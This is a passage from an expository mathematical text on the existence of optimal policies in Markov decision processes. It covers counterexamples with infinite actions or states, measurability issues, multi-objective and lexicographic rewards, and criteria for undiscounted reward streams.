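where E is the expected value. This number is called a certainty equivalent, because the agent treats the uncertain value as equal to receiving that number for sure. The risky action then gets about 0.64 and the safe action still gets 1, so the safe action wins. Either rule makes the two actions comparable, but each adds an attitude to risk that stochastic dominance leaves open.

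Once the agent has such a rule, the theorem for finitely many policies may apply again. Stachurski and Sargent prove that it does for a model with finitely many states and actions, random shocks to rewards and a discount factor below 1. They replace the expectation over next states with a certainty equivalent that preserves order, leaves constants unchanged, and rises by at most c when all continuation values rise by c. These assumptions make every policy operator a contraction, so an optimal policy exists and policy iteration finds it. The formula above has these three properties, as do the median and other quantiles.

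### Infinitely many actions

Even when all values are comparable, an infinite set of actions may have no best member. Suppose there is one state, and the agent can take any action n = 1, 2, 3, … for a reward of 1 − 1/n. For any continuation value v, action n gives 1 − 1/n + γv, which increases with n, so no action is best and regularity fails.

The least upper bound of the rewards is 1, so the Bellman equation becomes v = 1 + γv and still has a solution, v = 1/(1 − γ). No policy attains this value, even one that uses memory or randomization, because every reward is below 1.

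One common fix is to make the action set compact, which roughly means that it includes the limits its members approach. We can do this here by adding a limiting action "∞". If that action gives a reward of 1, always taking it is optimal. If it gives 0, there is still no optimal policy, because the reward drops suddenly at the limit. The fix therefore also needs a continuity condition.

*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2026) gives versions of this repair for discounted rewards. One version requires bounded rewards that are upper semicontinuous, meaning that the reward can't suddenly drop when the state and action reach a limit, though it may jump up. The actions available in each state must form a compact set, and if they all lie in some open set, so must all actions available at nearby states. The expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state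 must also vary continuously with the current state and action. Under these conditions, some action attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, and an optimal deterministic stationary policy exists.

Without a best action, the agent can still settle for a policy that is almost optimal. Let v* be the least upper bound of the values of all policies, and suppose that it solves the Bellman equation. For any ε > 0, let σ choose an action in each state that comes within ε(1 − γ) of the upper bound, so that

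T_σv* ≥ v* − ε(1 − γ).

Following σ for one step therefore loses at most ε(1 − γ) compared with v*. A second step adds a loss of at most γε(1 − γ), a third adds at most γ²ε(1 − γ), and so on. The total loss is at most ε, so v_σ ≥ v* − ε. In the example with γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, always taking action 20 is enough, because it is worth 1.9 and the upper bound is 2.

Light's theorem guarantees such a policy when there are countably many states and rewards are bounded, because the agent can choose a nearly best action separately in each state. Compact action sets alone don't guarantee an optimal policy in this case, as the limiting action with reward 0 shows.

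### Waiting for a larger reward

An infinite set of states can cause a different failure, even if each state has only two actions. *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1971) gives an example with states 1, 2, 3, …, which we restate using rewards instead of costs, with γ = 1/2. In state i, the agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to state i + 1, or stop, which gives a reward of (1 − 1/i)2ⁱ and ends the process.

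| State where the agent stops | Reward for stopping | Discounted value from state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 921.6 | 1.80 |
| never | none | 0 |

Starting from state i, the agent reaches state n after n − i steps. Stopping there is worth

(1/2)ⁿ⁻ⁱ · (1 − 1/n)2ⁿ = (1 − 1/n)2ⁱ.

Waiting one more step before stopping is always better, but waiting forever is worth nothing. The least upper bound from state i is 2ⁱ, and no policy attains it. Memory doesn't help, because only one history leads from the starting state to any later decision. Let pₙ be the probability that the agent stops in state n under a given policy. The policy is worth 2ⁱ times the sum of pₙ(1 − 1/n), and this sum is below 1 because the probabilities add up to at most 1.

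The program is regular because, of any two numbers, one is at least as high as the other. If V contains every list of real numbers, well-posedness fails. The operator for always waiting replaces v(i) with v(i + 1)/2, so v(i) = c · 2ⁱ is a fixed point for any constant c. Only c = 0 gives the true value of waiting forever.

These extra fixed points interfere with the first step of the theorem's proof. The upper bound v*(i) = 2ⁱ solves the Bellman equation, because waiting gives 2ⁱ⁺¹/2 = 2ⁱ and stopping gives (1 − 1/i)2ⁱ, which is less. The greedy policy for v* is therefore to wait in every state, but this policy has value 0, not v*. Since no optimal policy exists, a smaller value space that excludes the extra fixed points must violate some other assumption of the theorem.

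Hordijk and Tijms gave this example because an earlier one had shown only that no deterministic stationary policy was optimal. In the earlier process, a randomized policy achieved an infinite expected return. A randomized policy can also do so here if we change the reward for stopping in state i to 4ⁱ. From state 1, stopping in state n is worth 2ⁿ⁺¹, so any deterministic policy has a finite value. If the agent instead tosses a coin in each state and stops on heads, it stops in state n with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each state then adds 2 to the expected return, so the total is infinite.

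### Bounded rewards and near-optimal policies

Bounded rewards prevent both failures when the agent discounts the future. If no reward exceeds M in size, we can take V to be the lists whose entries are at most M/(1 − γ) in size, which excludes lists like 2ⁱ. By the same contraction argument as for finite processes, the Bellman operator and every policy operator then each have exactly one fixed point. If each state also has finitely many actions, the program is regular, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal even with infinitely many states.

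Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, replaces the bound on rewards with a bound on how much they change. The difference between the expected reward at the next step and the current reward must stay within fixed limits, whatever the state, the action and the rule used at the next step. For example, a process can give a reward of i in state i if i changes by at most 1 per step. Under Harrison's conditions, for any ε > 0, some stationary policy comes within ε of the upper bound, and an optimal stationary policy exists when there are finitely many actions. In the example by Hordijk and Tijms, an agent can wait without reward and then receive an arbitrarily large reward for stopping, so the change in reward is unbounded.

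In that example, no stationary policy comes within a fixed ε of the upper bound from every state. If the agent stops in state i with probability qᵢ, it loses at least qᵢ · 2ⁱ/i relative to the upper bound there. To keep the loss below ε, qᵢ must be less than εi/2ⁱ. These probabilities shrink so quickly that an agent starting from a large enough i will probably never stop, and will then lose almost everything.

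A stationary policy can still achieve any fraction of the upper bound below 1. If the agent waits in every state before n and stops in every state from n onward, it gets at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the upper bound, wherever it starts. With n = 100, it gets at least 99%. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proves a similar result for nonnegative rewards in general. Given a distribution over starting states and any fraction below 1, some stationary policy earns at least that fraction of the best possible expected total reward from almost every starting state under that distribution.

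Bounded rewards may not guarantee a best stationary policy if the agent cares only about the long-run average. Suppose the agent can either move from state i to i + 1 for a reward of 0, or settle in state i and receive 1 − 1/i at every later step. Settling later always gives a higher average, but never settling gives 0. An average-reward operator averages the next states' values, so every constant list of values is a fixed point, and well-posedness fails.

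### Choices that are too irregular

When there are uncountably many states, even a reward that is always 0 or 1 can cause measurability problems. The usual theory allows only measurable policies and values, meaning ones regular enough to calculate expected values. A common requirement is Borel measurability, which covers sets built from intervals by countably many standard operations, and functions defined in terms of those sets.

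Light describes an example that David Blackwell published in 1965. States and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the pair (state, action) is in a certain Borel set B, and 0 otherwise. Let E be the set of states in which some action earns 1. Blackwell chose B so that E is not a Borel set, which is possible even though B is Borel.

Suppose the agent values all next states at 0. A greedy policy would have to earn 1 in every state in E, because for each of those states some constant policy earns 1. Its one-step reward would then be 1 exactly on E. But a Borel measurable policy produces a Borel measurable reward, and E isn't a Borel set. So although every state has a best action, no Borel measurable policy takes a best action in all of them, and no greedy policy exists.

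One repair permits a larger class of policies, called universally measurable. With suitable bounded rewards and transitions, some policy in this class is nearly optimal from every state. Another repair keeps the original class but allows exceptions at some starting states. Furukawa (1968), in *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws*, cites Blackwell's theorem that for any distribution over starting states and any ε > 0, a discounted problem has a stationary policy that any given rival policy can beat by more than ε only on a set of starting states with probability zero.

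### Easier tests for stability

The general theorem leaves the task of showing that each policy operator has exactly one fixed point. Stachurski and Peng (2025), in *Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space*, make this easier by assuming that agents can add and scale values as well as compare them. One of their tests compares the effect of a policy operator with that of a simpler linear operator K. The inequality

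|T_σv − T_σw| ≤ K|v − w|

must hold for all v and w in V, and applying K repeatedly must shrink the difference to zero.

This condition allows discounting to vary with the state. Suppose a process alternates between two states, with discount factors of 1.2 and 0.5. The first factor increases the difference between two lists of values, but every two steps multiply the difference by 0.6, so it shrinks toward zero. In the example by Hordijk and Tijms, K replaces v(i) with v(i + 1)/2. If two lists differ by 2ⁱ in each state i, K leaves the difference unchanged, so the test correctly fails.

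Stachurski and Peng also use a test for concave operators, which applies when, roughly, raising continuation values brings diminishing gains. The Bellman operator may not be concave even if every policy operator is, because the maximum of concave functions needn't be concave. Stachurski and Peng therefore test only the policy operators, then use the completeness of the value space to find a solution to the Bellman equation.

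*Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (Peng, Stachurski and Yang, 2026) removes the need for a fixed rate of shrinkage. The value space has a notion of convergence that respects the order, and each policy operator must have a single fixed point that its repeated application approaches from any starting values. This condition, called global stability, implies order stability, so if the program is also regular and the Bellman equation has a solution, an optimal policy exists.

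They illustrate the difference with an undiscounted process that counts down to 0. In state k above 0, the agent can leave at a cost of 1 or move to state k − 1 at a cost of 1/2ᵏ. In state 0, it can leave at no cost. Waiting until state 0 costs 1 − 1/2ᵏ in total, so it is always better than leaving early.

Contraction fails because the largest difference between two initial guesses for the continuation costs need not shrink. If one guess is 0 everywhere and the other is 0.1 everywhere, then after n applications of the waiting policy's operator, the results still differ by 0.1 in every state above n. But in any particular state, the difference disappears after finitely many applications, because the agent reaches 0 and leaves. This state-by-state convergence is enough for global stability.

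Peng and colleagues apply the result to a general stopping problem with bounded costs. Their conditions concern the policy that stops only when stopping costs no more than waiting one more step. An optimal policy exists if this policy eventually stops with probability 1 and its expected total waiting cost has the same finite bound from every state. For example, a statistician may pay for each observation before choosing between two hypotheses. If the observations have different distributions under the two hypotheses, these conditions hold and an optimal stopping rule exists.

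Global stability doesn't replace regularity. Peng and colleagues leave open what survives when greedy policies exist for only some values in V.

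## Several rewards at once

An agent with several rewards may have no greedy policy, because the best action for one reward may not be the best for another. If the process is finite and discounted, we can still learn a lot about it from the single-reward processes we get by taking different weighted sums of the rewards.

Each step now gives a vector of n rewards, all with the same discount factor γ below 1. A policy may use the whole history and randomize. The value of a policy π from state s is the vector V^π(s), which lists the expected discounted total of each reward. The agent compares these vectors by the Pareto order. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a mining company whose policies yield different amounts of several minerals.

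### Weighting the rewards

If the company knows the price of each mineral, it can compare policies by the money they bring in. More generally, suppose the agent gives each reward a positive weight, and write w·r for the weighted sum of the rewards in a vector r. Since we can add up the rewards in any order,

w·V^π(s) = the expected discounted total of w·r under π from s.

The weighted problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with w·r as its only reward. By the standard theorem, some deterministic stationary policy σ has a weighted value from every state at least as high as that of any other policy, including those that use memory or randomization.

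This policy is also Pareto-maximal from every state. If another policy were strictly better from some state, its value there would be at least as high for every reward and higher for at least one. Because all the weights are positive, its weighted value would then be higher than σ's, which contradicts σ having the highest weighted value from every state. So **every finite discounted process with vector rewards has a deterministic stationary policy that is maximal from every state**. The weights let the agent compare values that the Pareto order leaves incomparable, as a completed ranking did for processes with a fixed number of steps.

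For example, suppose the machine from the first section gives both earlier sets of rewards at once: (2, 10) for running hard, (1, 9) for running gently and (0, 0) for repair. With γ = 1/2, "always hard" has value (3.2, 16) from the working state and "always gentle" has value (2, 18). "Always hard" has the higher weighted value exactly when the first weight is more than 5/3 times the second.

An agent may have to plan before it knows the weights. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that should keep travel times and pollution low, where the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. The operator can prepare a set of policies that contains a best one for every price, instead of making a new plan every day. Finitely many deterministic stationary policies are enough, and for the machine there are only two.

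The weighting argument fails if each reward has its own discount factor. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that an agent that adds up such rewards may have no stationary policy, deterministic or randomized, that is even nearly optimal. Suppose one action earns 1 unit of a reward discounted by 0.9 per step, and another earns 2 units of a reward discounted by 0.5. At step t, the first action adds 0.9ᵗ to the total and the second adds 2 · 0.5ᵗ, so the second adds more only at steps 0 and 1. Switching from the second action to the first at step 2 gives a total of 11.1, but no stationary policy gives more than 10.

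### A policy that is best for every reward

A maximal policy may be incomparable to others, so it need not be optimal. To find out when an optimal policy exists, we can solve the process separately for each reward. Let vᵢ*(s) be the highest value of reward i from state s, and call an action optimal for reward i in s if it attains the maximum in the Bellman equation for vᵢ*. Then **some policy is optimal from every state exactly when each state has an action that is optimal for all the rewards**.

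Suppose first that each state has such an action. The deterministic stationary policy that takes these actions solves every reward's Bellman equation, so it attains vᵢ*(s) for every reward i and state s. No policy can exceed any of these values, so this policy is optimal.

Suppose that some policy π, possibly randomized and history-dependent, is optimal from every state. For each reward i, some policy attains vᵢ*(s), and π is at least as good, so π attains it too. The value of π for reward i is an average over the actions it might take first in s. No action can give more than vᵢ*(s), so each of these must give exactly vᵢ*(s). Each is therefore optimal for every reward.

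In the machine example, running hard gives more of both rewards in the current step. But always running gently gives more of the second reward in the long run, so no action in the working state is optimal for both rewards, and no policy is optimal from that state. If the second reward were 3 for running hard and 1 for running gently, running hard would be optimal for both rewards, and "always hard" would be an optimal policy.

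### White's example

Deterministic stationary policies may look better than they are if the agent compares them only with each other. Douglas White examined nonstationary policies in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). Roijers and colleagues adapt one of White's examples, which has a single state and three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

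| Policy | Kind | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | stationary, deterministic | (30, 0) |
| Always the second action | stationary, deterministic | (0, 30) |
| Always the third action | stationary, deterministic | (10, 10) |
| Alternate the first two, starting with the first | time-dependent, deterministic | (15.8, 14.2) |
| Toss a fair coin between the first two at each step | stationary, randomized | (15, 15) |

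None of the three deterministic stationary policies is strictly better than another, so all three are maximal among policies of that kind. But alternating and tossing a coin are both strictly better than always taking the third action. Weighting the rewards also shows that the third policy is not maximal among all policies. For any weights that add up to 1, it scores 10, while the better of the first two policies scores at least 15. The first two are maximal among all policies, but each gives up one of the rewards entirely.

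As Roijers and colleagues note, alternating beats the third policy whenever γ is above 1/2. If γ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the agent can beat it by taking the first action once and the second from then on. Below 1/3, no deterministic policy is strictly better than the third. If a plan starts with the first action, for instance, later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for the second reward missed at the start. Tossing a coin is still better than the third policy, because it gives an expected reward of (1.5, 1.5) at every step.

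If the discount factor is high enough, an agent can vary its actions over time instead of randomizing. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) considers a single state with two actions, whose rewards are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and γ = 1/2. To get a given share of the total from the first reward, the agent writes that share in binary and takes the first action at each step where the digit is 1. For a share of 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary, it takes the first action at the first and third steps and the second action at all others, for a value of (1.25, 0.75). Every share gives a different maximal value, so there are infinitely many maximal values.

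Varying actions over time can't replace randomizing if the agent has only one choice to make. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which the first action determines which of two costs the agent incurs at every later step. With γ = 0.9, each deterministic policy has a cost of (9, 0) or (0, 9). Choosing the first action by tossing a fair coin gives an expected cost of (4.5, 4.5), which is also maximal, and no deterministic policy can match it, even one that uses the full history. Yet randomizing may be unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment, where a doctor may not want to choose by tossing a coin.

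### The set of attainable values

For a given starting state, the set of values of all policies is the convex hull of the values of the deterministic stationary policies, meaning all weighted averages of those vectors. In White's example, this set is a triangle with corners (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10).

The agent can attain every point in the hull by drawing one deterministic stationary policy at random at the start and following it forever. Roijers and colleagues call this a mixture policy. Its value is the average of the deterministic policies' values, weighted by their probabilities of being drawn.

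No policy has a value outside the hull. If one did, a hyperplane would separate its value from the hull, so for some weights, possibly negative, the policy would have a higher weighted value than every deterministic stationary policy. This is impossible because weighting the rewards gives an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward, for which some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

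A mixture isn't always maximal, even if every policy in it is. If three policies are worth (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), an even mixture of the first and third is worth (1.5, 1.5), which is strictly worse than the second. Mixing policies whose values lie on the same outer face of the hull avoids this problem. Wakuta (1999) proves in *A note on the structure of value spaces* that when the values of some deterministic stationary policies generate a face, randomizing over those policies can attain every point on it.

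Following a mixture policy requires remembering the initial draw, but a stationary randomized policy can attain the same value from the same starting distribution. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the mixture policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of x(s, a) times the expected reward for a in s, so it depends only on these frequencies. In each state, let the stationary policy choose each action in proportion to its frequency there. A state's total frequency is its starting probability plus γ times the expected discounted number of transitions into it. Under the stationary policy, these equations have only one solution, and the mixture policy's frequencies satisfy them. The two policies therefore have the same frequencies and the same value.

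The possible tables of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners come from deterministic stationary policies. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) uses this fact to plan backup components and maintenance. It looks only for deterministic stationary policies that no randomized stationary policy dominates. This rule would exclude the third policy in White's example.

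According to Roijers and colleagues, Feinberg and Shwartz showed that an agent with M + 1 rewards can attain every maximal value by making at most M random choices within some fixed number of steps and then following a deterministic stationary policy. With two rewards, one random choice is therefore enough. In White's example, the agent can get (15, 15) by taking the first action six times, taking it a seventh time with probability 0.59, and otherwise taking the second action.

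### Different starting states

A stationary policy can match another policy's value for a single starting state or a single distribution over starting states. One stationary policy can't always match another policy's values from every state, although Rodriguez-Soto states that it can. In a counterexample from Feinstein and colleagues, a process moves at random between states A and B, whatever the agent does, and at each step the agent chooses which of two costs to incur. An agent that remembers where it started can incur only the first cost when it starts in A and only the second when it starts in B. No policy that depends only on the current state and the step number can do both.

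For this reason, Feinstein and colleagues work with whole value functions, each of which lists one policy's values from all states. They show that the set of attainable value functions satisfies a set version of the Bellman equation. If the agent follows any rule for one step and then any policy whose value function is in the set, the resulting value function is also in the set, and every function in the set arises this way.

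This equation has several solutions, unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, and the attainable set is the largest of them. In the one-state process with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) and γ = 1/2, the attainable values form the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The same segment without its endpoints also satisfies the equation, and so does the empty set.

Memory also matters when the number of steps is fixed. In 1982 White proposed a set recursion like Henig's for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the step number. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) shows that the recursion can give returns that no such policy attains. In a process with two states, two actions and three decisions, the 64 policies of this kind have six maximal returns between them. The recursion gives 13, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the 64 attains.

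The extra returns come from plans that depend on an earlier state. Such a plan may follow one continuation from one state and a different continuation from another, and the two may require different actions if they later reach the same state at the same step. Mifrani proves that the recursion is correct if policies can remember the states they have visited. It is also correct if transitions are deterministic or if there are at most two decisions.

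### Testing whether a policy is maximal

*Optimal stationary policies in the vector-valued Markov decision process* (Wakuta, 1992) studies when a stationary policy is maximal among all policies, including randomized and history-dependent ones. It uses scalarization, which replaces a vector with a single number, and gives a necessary condition and a different sufficient condition.

In vector problems, conditions of this kind often differ in whether they allow weights of zero. A policy is maximal if it maximizes a weighted sum with all weights positive. If the set of attainable values is convex, the usual separation argument gives a weaker converse, that every maximal policy maximizes a weighted sum with nonnegative weights, some of which may be zero. For example, if the attainable values form the quarter of the unit disc where both coordinates are nonnegative, the point (1, 0) is maximal but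 maximizes a weighted sum only when the second weight is zero. A policy that maximizes a sum with some zero weights may not be maximal, as we saw when filling gaps in preferences.

In a finite discounted process, this gap does not occur for any given start, because the attainable values form a polytope, and every maximal point of a polytope maximizes some weighted sum with all weights positive.

We can then test a deterministic stationary policy σ by looking for suitable weights. For given weights w, the policy is optimal for the weighted reward if no single change of action helps, that is, if

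w·[r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V^σ(s′)] ≤ w·V^σ(s)

for every state s and action a, where r(s, a) is the expected reward vector. Once we have calculated V^σ, these are linear inequalities in the weights. Wakuta (1995), in *Vector-valued Markov decision processes and the systems of linear inequalities*, characterizes the maximal deterministic stationary policies by such systems and gives an algorithm that finds all of them. It solves the systems by Fourier elimination, which removes one unknown at a time.

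In White's example, the third policy has value (10, 10). Taking the first action once and then returning to this policy has value (3, 0) + 0.9 · (10, 10) = (12, 9), so the test requires 12w₁ + 9w₂ ≤ 10w₁ + 10w₂, or 2w₁ ≤ w₂. The same check for the second action requires 2w₂ ≤ w₁. No positive weights satisfy both inequalities, so the third policy fails the test. The first policy passes, for example with weights 2 and 1.

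Requiring the same weights in every state is stricter than necessary if a policy only has to be maximal from each state separately. In the second coin example, taking (0, 1) after heads and (1, 0) after tails was maximal in each state, but the two choices need different weights, and together they make a plan that is strictly worse than another. *Vector maxima for infinite-horizon stationary Markov decision processes* (1998) similarly defines one set of solutions that are maximal from a given state and another set that are maximal from all states.

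### One reward before another

An agent may care so much more about one reward, such as safety, than another, such as performance, that no gain in the second can make up for a loss in the first. Under this lexicographic preference, the agent compares policies by the first reward, breaks ties by the second, breaks remaining ties by the third, and so on.

This ranking is complete and satisfies full independence, but it isn't continuous. The vector (1/n, 0) is better than (0, 1) for every n, but the limit (0, 0) is worse.

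The lexicographic order also has no real-valued utility function in general, a result that Rodriguez-Soto credits to Gérard Debreu. A single choice among rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) is enough to show this. By randomizing, the agent can get an expected reward of either (x, 1 − x) or (x, 1) for any x between 0 and 1. A utility function would have to give (x, 1) a higher number, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gap for a larger x would lie entirely above the gap for a smaller one, so each gap would contain a rational number that no other gap contains. But there are more values of x than rational numbers, so no such function exists.

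A deterministic stationary policy is nevertheless optimal, and we can find it by solving one ordinary process per reward.

1. Solve the process for the first reward. In each state, keep only the actions that are optimal for it.
2. Solve the smaller process for the second reward, and again keep only the optimal actions.
3. Repeat this for the remaining rewards, then choose any remaining action in each state.

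The resulting policy σ is at least as good as any other policy π from any start. If π earns less of the first reward, σ is better. If π earns as much as σ, it has no chance of taking an action that step 1 removed, because that would lower its expected first reward. So π is also a policy in the smaller process, where it can't earn more of the second reward than σ does. The same reasoning applies to each later reward.

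Suppose the first reward is 5 for running the machine hard, 4 for running it gently and 0 for repair, with γ = 1/2. Both deterministic stationary policies are worth 8 from the working state, so step 1 keeps both actions. Suppose the second reward is 1 for every step in which the machine works. Always running gently is worth 2 of this reward and always running hard is worth 1.6, so the agent runs the machine gently. If the first reward for running hard were 5.01 instead of 5, always running hard would be worth 8.016 of the first reward, and the agent would choose it regardless of the second.

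A lexicographically optimal policy is also maximal in the Pareto order, because improving some rewards without reducing the others is also a lexicographic improvement. The procedure solves for each reward separately, so it works even if every reward has its own discount factor. A process with different discount factors therefore still has a maximal deterministic stationary policy, although the weighting argument doesn't apply.

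### Scoring the value vector

Another way to make every pair of policies comparable is to apply a utility function u to the value vector and prefer the policy with the higher u(V^π(s)). A weighted sum is one such function. Rodriguez-Soto asks which other utility functions guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

If u is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum of its arguments, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state. For example, an agent that maximizes e^(2x + y) ranks policies in the same order as one that maximizes 2x + y.

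If u is merely continuous, each starting state has an optimal stationary policy, but it may have to be randomized. The values attainable from that state form the convex hull of finitely many points. This set is closed and bounded, so u has a maximum on it, and some stationary policy attains the value where that maximum occurs.

An agent that wants a balanced result may need to randomize. The Chebyshev function scores a vector x by its distance from a target vector t in the worst component,

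−max over i of wᵢ|tᵢ − xᵢ|.

In White's example, let the target be (30, 30) and both weights be 1. The first two policies score −30, the third scores −20, and the fair coin scores −15. No policy does better than the coin, because the two rewards never add up to more than 30. An agent limited to deterministic stationary policies would pick the third, the only one of the three that other policies dominate.

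The existence result for continuous functions depends on scoring the expected vector. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that scores a total by its smaller entry. The agent collects either (5, 0) or (3, 3), with equal probability, and then must choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it chooses (0, 5) after (5, 0) and (4, 4) after (3, 3), its total is (5, 5) or (7, 7), so its expected total is (6, 6). Choosing by a fair coin toss, regardless of the past, gives the same expected total. But if the agent scores each outcome and then averages the scores, using the past gives 6, while no policy that ignores the past gives more than 5.5.

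### Utilities without an optimal policy

Even with a continuous utility, the best policy may depend on the starting state. This was true for the agent that wanted a total close to (3.5, 20) and used a Chebyshev function with weights 1 and 1/19 to choose between (2, 20) and (3, 1).

Rodriguez-Soto proves that the conflict can remain when the utility is smooth and always rises with each reward. In the same process, let

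u(x, y) = √(x² + 1) + y/20.

| Start | Utility of choosing (2, 20) | Utility of choosing (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First state, which adds (1, 0) | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Second state | 3.24 | 3.21 |

Randomizing doesn't help, because from either starting state every mixture scores less than the better option. So no stationary policy is optimal from both states. According to Rodriguez-Soto's theorem, no policy of any kind is optimal from both, but the example doesn't rule out policies that use the step number. An agent that takes (2, 20) at step 0 and (3, 1) at step 1 chooses the better option from either starting state.

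Rodriguez-Soto calls a policy contradictory if it is optimal from the starting state but later takes actions that look suboptimal under the same utility. An algorithm that checks only the starting state would not detect the contradiction.

A second theorem shows that if the utility isn't continuous, there may be no optimal policy even from one state. Suppose the agent chooses once between rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its utility for expected rewards (x, y) is x/2 + y, plus 1 if x is above 0. The agent mostly wants the second reward but also wants some of the first. If it takes the first action with probability p > 0, its utility is 2 − p/2, so a smaller p is always better. But p = 0 gives only 1. No policy reaches the upper bound of 2, as in the earlier examples with no best action.

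An earlier version of this work, *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, used the utility 1/|x − y|, with a value of 0 when x = y. In the same process this gives 1/|2p − 1|, which grows without limit as p approaches 1/2. The newer example is stronger because its utility always increases with both rewards, while the earlier utility is lower at (2, 0) than at (1, 0).

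The utilities in both theorems violate one-way independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good vectors to be as good as either one. Under the first utility, such a mixture can be worse than both vectors, and under the second it can be better than both.

Full independence would rule out both problems. Melvin Hausner proved that ranking vectors with a complete order that satisfies full independence amounts to comparing one weighted sum, then breaking ties with another, and so on. We can treat each weighted sum as a reward and apply the lexicographic procedure. So **if a ranking of value vectors is complete and satisfies full independence, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state**, even if the ranking isn't continuous.

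### Utilities with the same maximal policies

A utility function can help find maximal policies even if it doesn't reproduce the whole preference. For a lexicographic preference in a finite process, a weighted sum of the rewards works if the first reward has a large enough weight. In the example where running hard gave 5.01, the two policies had values (8.016, 1.6) and (8, 2). If the second reward has a weight of 1, the first must have a weight above 25 for the agent to choose the right policy. The weight needed depends on the process, so no fixed weight works for all of them.

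Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility quasi-representative if, from a given state, its optimal policies are exactly the preference's maximal policies. In a finite process, a single utility can meet this condition for every state if the preference is complete and transitive and has at least one maximal policy from each state.

To construct the utility, the proof takes a best value vector from each state and ranks these vectors by the preference. The lowest gets a utility of 1, the next gets 2, and so on. Any vector equally good as one of these gets the same utility, and all others get 0. From each state, the best vectors then have the highest utility. However, this utility doesn't help improve a poor policy, because most poor policies score 0. A large weight on the first reward is more helpful when it is available.

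This result doesn't extend to incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent with the Pareto order makes one choice from options that depend on the starting state.

| Starting state | Options | Maximal policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3) or (2, 0) | all, including randomized ones |
| 2 | (0, 3) or (1, 0) | all, including randomized ones |
| 3 | (2, 0) or (1, 0) | only (2, 0) |

A quasi-representative utility would have to give (0, 3) and (2, 0) the same number because of state 1, and (0, 3) and (1, 0) the same number because of state 2. So (2, 0) and (1, 0) would also have the same number, but state 3 requires (2, 0) to have a higher one. Therefore no single utility function can identify all the maximal policies, although an agent with this preference can still use positive weights to pick one from each state.

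## Undiscounted reward streams

An agent that doesn't discount gives a reward the same weight no matter when it arrives. This suits a planner who refuses to value later generations less than earlier ones. But in an endless process, the total reward usually fails to rank such an agent's policies. Rewards of 1 per step and 2 per step both add up to infinity, and rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1, … have running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which never converge.

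The agent can instead compare two reward streams by their running totals. Let σ_T(u) be the sum of the first T rewards in the stream u, with steps numbered from 1. Then σ_T(u − v) is u's total minus v's total after T steps.

### Four criteria

Jonsson compares four ways of turning these leads into a preorder.

| Criterion | Quantity it follows | u is at least as good as v when |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | the lead | lim inf σ_T(u − v) ≥ 0 |
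| Average reward | the lead per step | lim inf σ_T(u − v)/T ≥ 0 |
| Average overtaking | the average of the leads so far | lim inf [σ₁(u − v) + … + σ_T(u − v)]/T ≥ 0 |
| 1-optimality | the discounted lead | lim inf Σ δᵗ(uₜ − vₜ) ≥ 0 |

T goes to infinity in the first three rows, and the discount factor δ rises to 1 in the last row. The lower limit, lim inf, is the lowest level that a quantity approaches again and again. Each criterion therefore leaves two streams unranked exactly when its quantity keeps falling below some negative number and rising above some positive one. David Blackwell introduced 1-optimality in 1962, and Arthur Veinott introduced average overtaking in 1966.

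The average reward is the most widely studied of the four criteria, but it is unaffected by the rewards in any finite number of steps. In an example from Lewis and Puterman's *Bias Optimality*, the agent first chooses between a reward of 100 and a reward of 1, then receives 1 at every later step. Both choices have an average of 1, so the average-reward criterion ranks them equally, while the other three rank the 100 higher. Lewis and Puterman also describe a warehouse manager who could follow any ordering policy for a finite time and still achieve the optimal average cost.

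None of the four criteria ranks every pair of streams. Suppose u has rewards of 1 and 0 in alternate blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, … steps, and v has the opposite reward at each step. By the end of a long block, the stream with reward 1 in that block is ahead by about 0.82 per step, averaged over all steps so far. By the end of the next block, the other stream is ahead by as much. All four quantities keep changing sign, so all four criteria leave u and v unranked.

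### A lead that changes hands forever

Overtaking can fail on much simpler streams. Jonsson adapts an example from Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*. The process has three states and no chance events, and the agent makes one choice, in the first state. Action a₁ gives a reward of 2 and leads to the second state, while a₂ gives a reward of c and leads to the third. From then on the process alternates between the second and third states, paying 0 on leaving the second and 2 on leaving the third. The two reward streams are

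u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) for a₁ and v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) for a₂.

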